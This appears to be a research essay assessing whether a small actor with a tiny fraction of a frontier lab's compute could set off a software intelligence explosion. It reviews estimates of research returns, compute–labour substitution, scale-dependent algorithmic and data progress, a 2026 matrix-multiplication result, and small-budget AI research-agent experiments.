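Eth and Davidson trust the image recognition figure for r most, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high. After allowing for improvements that these measures miss, such as new abilities and better tools around a model, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing for experiments every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the extra chips.

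Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 depends on a series of judgements. They start from 1.4 and double it because more efficient training also allows better models, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines, each of which makes new, easy discoveries possible. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the ideas that people and weaker AI will have used up by the time AI can do all the research. The range around the resulting 1.2 is so wide that they put the odds that progress would speed up at about 60%.

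The cut for machine size should matter most to a small actor. Thousands of universities, companies and hobbyists have had years to look for improvements that work on a few chips. Returns could therefore be lower at that scale than on the giant clusters that only a handful of companies can use, although none of these estimates separates the two.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Adding AI researchers may not keep speeding up progress if the supply of chips is fixed. If careful thought can replace trial runs, labour and experiment compute are what economists call substitutes, and more researchers can keep speeding up progress on the same chips. If researchers have to test every important idea on a lot of hardware, the two are complements, and beyond some point extra researchers mostly wait, like extra bakers in a bakery with one oven.

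Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a fixed supply of one limits what any amount of the other can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion on fixed chips is possible with σ above 1 if the returns to research are good enough. With σ below 1, an explosion would require better algorithms to make further ones so much easier to find that a constant team of human researchers could set it off without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

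The estimate of σ is based on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs can use computing in place of people, they should have bought a lot more of it per employee, and they did. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing. These experiments kept getting more expensive because the models kept growing, even as each operation became cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

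The same data thus support opposite answers. They are also thin, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data on research computing are the weakest. The paper has a figure only for OpenAI in 2024, when the company reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training, and it assumes the same ratio for every company in every year. As the paper points out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. On the other hand, taking the size of training runs into account reversed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

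A small actor's prospects depend heavily on how large an experiment must be to be useful. A group that wants to improve small models can run many tests close to the size of the models it trains, but a group that needs to know what works in the largest models can't run even one test at that size.

Davidson had already defended the possibility of a software explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), replying to researchers at Epoch AI who had cited a study of American factories that estimated σ between workers and equipment at 0.7. If AI research were like that, and labour and computing mattered equally, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Davidson uses ρ = 1 − 1/σ, which is zero when σ is 1 and negative for complements. The table gives the ceilings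 for a large lab, and its last column scales them down for an actor with 1/10,000 of the lab's experiment compute.

| ρ | Lab's top speed, relative to its present speed | Small actor's top speed, relative to the lab's present speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 1/5,000 |
| −0.4 (factories) | 6 times | 1/1,800 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 1/310 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 1/10 |
| 0 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

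Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons. Factory studies compare places where the ratio of workers to equipment differs by perhaps a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure only the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers would be smarter and faster too. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best employee. Over longer periods, firms adapt how they work to whatever they have plenty of, and AI that thinks quickly might reorganise research in days.

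Davidson's most direct reply is that progress needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could argue that only experiments near the frontier count. But the number of those that anyone could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and algorithmic progress did not slow down. The growing number of researchers may have made up for the loss, but that would mean researchers can partly replace such experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero.

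Davidson's case only partly helps a small actor, because it is mostly about what an enormous supply of AI labour could do with a fixed stock of chips. A small actor would have little AI labour, since AI researchers also run on chips. The more useful point for a small group is that some research, such as work on post-training changes, needs few large experiments. Eth and Davidson also note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. A small group could make similar forecasts, but it would need someone else's cluster to test them.

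Researchers' guesses suggest that a shortage of computing might hurt less than the ceilings imply. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with 1/10,000 of the computing would still work at about an eighth of the normal speed. This estimate deserves little trust, because it extends a guess about a tenfold cut to a ten-thousandfold one and because it applies to human researchers, who don't need chips to think.

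Davidson estimates an overall 10–40% chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks. An explosion here means that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The estimate applies to someone who already has a lot of hardware.

### How large an explosion a big company might get

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after an AI company fully automated its research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much labour but the same stock of chips. The simulation draws four numbers at random from ranges the authors chose: the first jump in speed (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8), r, the distance to the limits of software, and how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

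In about 60% of the simulations, the software explosion packed more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and in about 20% it packed more than ten years into that time. In about 40%, three years of progress took four months or less. A year of progress is a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of new chips. By the paper's estimate, software has supplied about half of recent progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

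They checked two complications. When each new generation of AI had to train from scratch, the company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed. When AI took over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of fitting in ten years of progress rose to about 32%, but in that version they also used more favourable values for r and the limits.

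They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its least certain part is the estimate of how far efficiency is from its limits. They think efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and 10^16, based partly on adding up guesses about how far human learning is from the best possible. They also admit that weaker AI may find many of the easier improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for the explosion.

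None of these percentages applies to a small actor, because the simulated company keeps all its chips. With the paper's median values, an actor with the same AI but 1/10,000 of the chips would need nearly eight years for its first doubling of software, while the company would need about 11 days. Even with the largest first jump in the paper's range, the actor would need about two years. The company would have finished long before then, or would at least have much better software than the actor started with.

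### Whether AI yet improves AI enough to accelerate

Models that begin with full automation don't show how close the self-improvement loop is to sustaining itself now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to work this out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) by asking whether progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and the stock of computing stopped growing.

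One growth model measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has about the same effect as doubling training compute, which adds roughly 4.5 points. The model also uses r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. It sets r at about 1 because both have been roughly tripling each year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency has to double research productivity to keep the pace of progress steady. Spread over 4.5 points, this means each point must make research about 15% more productive, and progress accelerates if the gain is larger.

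The best available figure is about 9% per point, which comes from a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

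But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, but this doesn't show that such an acceleration has begun, because AI can make research faster without each gain leading to a larger one.

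The threshold does not depend on k, so in principle a small group could have a loop that accelerates, though this does not establish how much the group would gain. If software efficiency triples every year, an insight that improves it 10,000-fold is equivalent to more than eight years of everyone's progress, arriving all at once and in one place.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. Beyond that level, capability depends on the square of the compute. An actor with 1/10,000 of the lab's compute could reach only a hundred-millionth of what the lab could, on the paper's capability scale, however good its algorithms were. Real algorithms probably don't depend that heavily on the amount of compute, but if they depend on it at all, the simple equation overstates what a small actor could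 achieve.

The paper's other addition favours the small actor. Better AI earns money, which buys more chips, which improve the AI further. The paper applies this to both whole economies and single firms. A start-up with a striking insight could therefore raise k from 1/10,000 to a substantial value by selling access or attracting investors. That would take time and show rivals what was possible, and by the end the explosion would have a large institution behind it.

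### What AI researchers say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven participants had written relevant papers, eight came through conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The sample wasn't random, and people who think about the subject a lot were probably more willing to spend an hour on an interview.

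Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path to it: AI would first become very good at coding, then take over more and more of the research. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles.

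Computing came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some participants saw computing as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, and others saw it as a real barrier to an explosion. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, a small group would need either unusually good judgement or a lot of computing to test the ideas it couldn't judge.

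Many participants expected companies to keep research-capable AI for themselves. The paper's summary gives the number as 17 of 25, but its results section gives it as half of the 20 people who answered clearly. In ten interviews the reason was scarce computing, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. If companies hold such models back, outsiders will have to steal them or work with weaker ones.

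None of the 14 interview questions Field and colleagues asked was about actors outside the large labs. The questions covered how AI would speed up research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, what organisations would do with such systems, and which rules might reduce the risks. Field and colleagues also defined automated research by its contribution to "frontier AI models", which steered the conversation towards the companies that make them.

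For the smaller surveys behind Forethought's numbers, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Davidson asked five researchers how much faster progress would be if AI replaced every researcher at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden report that the answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. When the same people estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total came to about 14. Such a large difference between answers to nearly the same question shows how rough the starting point of the simulations is.

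In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) about the pace of the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A tripling could come from new chips and large companies alone, so these forecasts don't measure a small group's chances.

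In three of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants said without being asked that they doubted a company could keep its advantage for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other people make the same discoveries.

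## Measurements of how software progress has been made

Growth models usually treat better software as a single multiplier that is the same on ten chips as on a hundred thousand. On that assumption, a small group would get the same multiplier from a good idea as a large lab would. Some attempts to measure how fast software has improved, and what improved it, cast doubt on this assumption.

### How fast software improves

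Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train last year and an equally good one takes 10^23 this year, software has improved tenfold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the estimates in 2026 and described two methods, both of which use data on models that companies have already released. Some researchers choose a level of benchmark performance, plot the training compute of each model that reached it against its release date, and measure how steeply the line falls. Others write an equation that relates capability to compute and time, and fit it to all the models at once.

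Ho lists four studies of this kind, two by Ho and colleagues, one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher:

| Study | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
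| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are so wide mainly because there is little good data. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish new models. A trend fitted to a few points can then give absurd results. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an improvement in compute efficiency of more than 200 million times.

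The equations rely on assumptions that may be wrong. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. None of the studies fully captures progress in post-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

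Ho's best guess is that software progresses by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50, though Ho admits that this guess might change from day to day. The lower part of that range seems safe, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

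If software progress cuts the compute needed to train a given model tenfold each year, a group with 1/10,000 of a lab's compute could train a model as good as the lab's present one after four years. The wait would be 13 years if the cut were twofold each year, and less than two and a half years if it were fiftyfold. These figures assume that the improvements help a small training run as much as a large one.

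### Ideas that gain from scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet Ho points out that the two models have fairly similar designs. One possible explanation is that a few design changes became more valuable as training runs grew.

The main evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained small models of both kinds, the largest with 29 million parameters, on the same web text and measured how well each predicted the next word. In the paper's first version, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to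 match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Some prediction error is unavoidable. The rest falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for a Transformer and C^−0.067 for an LSTM, where C is training compute. Every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its efficiency advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. If a small group and a lab with 10,000 times its compute both switched from LSTMs to Transformers, the lab's efficiency gain would be about 36 times as large as the group's, in addition to the lab's advantage in chips.

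The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. They first followed the 2020 "Kaplan" rule, which put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and the amount of text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from published formulas, without training any models for this part. The two rules are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, but at 2 × 10^23 FLOP the newer one is nearly 10 times as compute-efficient.

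Everything else they tested made little difference. A Transformer with four later refinements was only 1.33 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, although the gains measured for each refinement separately multiply to 3.43. Researchers who combine improvements from separate papers may therefore count some gains twice.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved 21,400 times between 2017 and 2025 for the largest models. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10, which together make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), James Tillman calculates that the gain over the same period was 155 times for someone whose compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with every seven for the largest models,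 and almost all of the gain came from the Transformer. A group confined to small training runs would therefore have benefited greatly from the Transformer but gained little more for years afterward.

These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, or under 10^17 for LSTMs, while the totals extend to models that used about 10^23. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an old data-centre chip. A revised version of the paper lowers the estimate for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930 times to 3,360. In its sensitivity test, changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485 to 35,860 times, or from 17 to 2.16 million times with a less cautious method of extrapolation. Nobody has spent years tuning LSTMs at large scale, as people have with Transformers, so better settings might also narrow the gap between the two.

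Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat the study as conclusive proof that a single multiplier is the wrong model of algorithmic progress. Ho finds it suggestive, partly because it is one paper and partly because its yearly rate of 2.23 times is well below Ho's own guess. The evidence that Transformers have a growing advantage is convincing within the range the experiments covered, but the estimate of that advantage in the largest models is close to a guess. The estimate could also be too low, because the study counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Tillman cites other work that estimates the gain at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one case and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in another, and finds that it is still rising with compute.

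This also affects estimates of r, the returns to research, because they count gains from bigger training runs as gains from research. Ho thinks this makes them too high, though they also assume software progress of only threefold a year, which biases them downward. Overall, Ho has become more sceptical of an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, and gives about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI did the research.

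Tillman points out that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may reveal improvements that nobody could have noticed before, so there might be far more left to find if a software explosion began after another big increase in compute. However, only those with the larger runs could find these improvements.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

Ho's other explanation is that most of the progress came from data, and Ho credits Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) with the best case for it. Developers once trained models on raw web pages. They now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by AI and aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. A small model can also learn from a larger one's outputs, which is known as distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the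 model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so a small group can save this much only if someone else has already trained a good one. Millidge concedes that new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the gains from better training text with the gains from better recipes for building models. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on every combination, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe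 helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Switching both was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over the whole period. If the two gains were independent, the total would be about 44 times, so they must partly overlap.

This result is compatible with the one about Transformers, because each study left out what the other found most important. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and chose the best model size for each combination, so every recipe benefited from the Chinchilla rule. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing crashes and memory shortages that don't occur in small runs.

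Gains from better data may shrink with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text with what remained after each of five filters. For the smallest model, most of the filters helped regardless of training length. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results, after many passes over it. Some models improved when the researchers added pages whose words were in random order. They project that using all of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without filtering could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. Tillman puts current training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, so filters should remain useful for a while.

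A small group therefore benefits most from clean data, but this gives it no lead, since anyone can download the same public collections. To gain a lead, it would need a new way of improving data. Ryan Greenblatt has observed that automated researchers could find such improvements by trial and error, training models on different data and seeing which did best. The supply of text is a constraint, because most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from Common Crawl. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it. But the most valuable new data now includes practice environments for reinforcement learning, and large companies spend heavily on those.

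### What past discoveries cost

The Transformer is most valuable to people with huge clusters, but discovering it did not require one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into the papers behind 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at full speed could do that in about 11 hours. Barnett finds that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s.

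Some innovations took very few operations in total to develop but still needed a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. One of these, ZeRO, splits a model's training across many machines, and its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A group with a single machine couldn't have shown that ZeRO worked, even if it had thought of the idea.

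These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total compute used for each one also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which is far beyond most small groups. The growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, since people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to. Barnett expects researchers with less compute to use it more sparingly and thinks they might look for different kinds of ideas.

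Automated search still takes fairly little compute. According to *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), a complete search for better ways to pretrain a language model takes thousands of GPU-hours, and a search for reinforcement learning algorithms takes hundreds. Eight GPUs supply more than 1,300 GPU-hours in a week, so a small group could run such searches, though perhaps not many of them.

A more serious problem is knowing which results will hold up in larger models. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described how many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". One example is optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Ma (2025) tested ten of them after claims that new ones made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard choice, AdamW.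 The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that one family of optimizers lost its advantage in larger models, though two other new methods remained well ahead at 720 million parameters.

Researchers who test an idea only on small models can discard one that would have worked on larger models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, and its benefits became clear only when models grew. On a small version of GPT-2, Josephson's team found that three improvements that work at any size together had the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. Josephson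 thinks improvements that depend on scale may account for 99% of all past gains, and that developers need a lot of compute to find and confirm them.

The Transformer is a poor example of this, even though Josephson treats it as the main one. It beat the LSTM about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 can do in roughly a second. A small group could easily have noticed that, but it would have had more trouble recognising that the advantage would keep growing, because many other ideas also looked good in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues measured the growth on eight old chips, but they already knew which design had won.

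Josephson agrees with Davidson that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, but says "small" at a leading lab now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. With that much hardware, a lab can test an idea at several sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks as size increases. DeepSeek-V3's training run was small only by comparison, using less than a tenth as many chip-hours as the largest Llama 3.1 model but still 2.8 million.

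A small group that recognised such an idea might not have it to itself for long. Tillman argues that scale-dependent improvements become more obvious as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer, someone who built a bad one on a 2026 cluster might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but would still see at once that it was better. The labs are therefore likely to find this kind of idea on their own.

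### A breakthrough in matrix multiplication

The most useful discovery for a small group might be a way to greatly reduce the computation needed for something every AI system does. OpenAI, rather than a small group, made a breakthrough of that sort in 2026. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. In October OpenAI published a faster method for very large matrices, and on 24 November it published a proof that no exact method can have a better exponent, which measures how quickly the arithmetic grows with matrix size. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an internal AI model produced the research.

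The exponent describes how fast the work grows as matrices get bigger. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n^2 entries, and the textbook method does n multiplications for each, or n^3 in all, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen tried to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes at least eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). His method also works on larger matrices if one treats each as a 2-by-2 arrangement of blocks, then does the same with the blocks themselves. Doubling n then multiplies the work by only seven, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.81. Later methods had lowered the exponent to 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's two results together bring it to exactly 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8.

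The actual number of operations is roughly n raised to the exponent, multiplied by a constant that mathematicians usually ignore. If the constant were 1 for every method, the numbers for n = 10,000 would be:

| Method | Exponent | Operations | Saving over the textbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 10^12 | none |
| Strassen | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 6 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 | 330 times |
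| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 | 1,000 times |

The 2024 method was already supposed to give a 330-fold saving on the same terms, but it did not reduce the cost of AI by that much. At this size, the breakthrough adds only another factor of 3, which brings the supposed saving to a thousandfold.

The constants explain most of the difference between these figures and performance on real computers. If the new method's constant were 1,000 times the textbook method's, the two would take equally long at n = 10,000. If it were a million times as large, they would take equally long only at n = 100 million, where storing one matrix would take about 20 petabytes. These constants are only examples, but they show how a method with the best possible exponent can still be useless for any matrix anyone wants to multiply.

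The real speed of matrix multiplication also depends on memory access, how well chips can share the work, and the hardware itself, according to *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Chip designers have spent years making the textbook method fast. In May 2026, before the new result, the computer scientist Omri Weinstein wrote in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that the faster methods still struggle to beat conventional ones in everyday computation. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* likewise reports that the discovery won't suddenly make ChatGPT or other AI tools faster.

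Even with a constant factor of 1, the new method would help large developers more. It would multiply two n-by-n matrices with n^0.75 times fewer operations than the textbook method, which is about 180 times fewer for n = 1,000 and 5,600 times fewer for n = 100,000. Developers with bigger models tend to multiply bigger matrices, and they could use a published method as easily as anyone else.

The November proof also limits how much anyone could speed up exact matrix multiplication. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI wrote out the case without division in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The full paper gives a minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for any exact method. For n = 10,000 that is about 500 million, or 1/2,000 of what the textbook method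 uses. A group with 1/10,000 of a lab's chips could not fully make up for having fewer chips this way, even if it found the best possible method and kept it secret. It would have to accept approximate answers or invent a kind of model that needs far fewer multiplications.

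## Experiments with AI research agents on small budgets

A small group without one great idea could still find many small improvements, and AI agents now make that search cheap. An agent changes a training program, runs it, reads the result and tries something else, for days if necessary. These gains would contribute to an intelligence explosion only if they carried over to models capable enough to do research themselves, and the public experiments use much smaller models.

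### How well AI chooses experiments

A group that can afford only a few experiments needs to choose them well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, separately from how well it programs. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research and split the work between a researcher agent, which decided what to try and interpreted the results, and a coder agent, which wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. They tested twenty models as the researcher and always used Claude Opus 4.8 as the coder, so a model couldn't score better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours in total.

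The tasks are secret so that no future model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, including German and Zulu, and must choose the 500 million that best train a very small language model.

Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same coder and budget. They first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject, and couldn't use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. A model's score is the compute that the best attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically matched the best expert with less than half the compute. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, while the experts'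 attempts cost $9,123, most of it salary.

The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models have become much faster at reaching good results, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up.

A small group can easily afford $282, but a lab can use the same model, so its advantage in chips stays the same.

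The tasks were also easier than most research in that the researcher could see a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were worse than the experts at telling real gains from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked.

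None of the models invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found that every component was already in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so this may only show that 40 hours on one chip is too little to invent something new.

AI research agents may need fewer experiments if they think more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as compute-efficient and cost 53% more. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

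They also applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI does not yet improve research enough for progress to accelerate on its own. Adding the gain from better-chosen experiments would raise the estimate past that threshold for most plausible values, if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If people still received a third of the money, the estimate would pass the threshold at best in the upper half of the plausible range. The calculation also assumes that a trend measured on one chip applies to research at the largest labs.

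### What agents have achieved on a few chips

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, made this kind of search popular in March 2026. An agent worked for two days on the training program of a small language model, which was only 630 lines long. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. According to Kahn (2026) in *The Karpathy Loop*, the same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes another session with Karpathy's software, in which ten and a half hours on one H100 improved a model's prediction score by 2.82%. Some of the improvement came from fixing a mistake that skilled programmers had missed for months.

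Agents can make much larger gains if they can choose which resource to save. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 ten-minute training runs on one A100, an older data-centre chip, for a total of less than 17 hours of training per search. Each search tried to reduce the use of one resource and was allowed to make the model slightly worse. The best searches cut the number of parameters from 50 million to 13 million, or the training time from 600 seconds to 210. Chen and colleagues then gave these discoveries to a new search that aimed for quality, and trained the resulting model for an hour. It needed about 2% fewer bits than the original to encode unseen text, at essentially the same size. The discoveries were still useful in a run six times as long, but an hour on one chip is very far from the conditions in a large lab.

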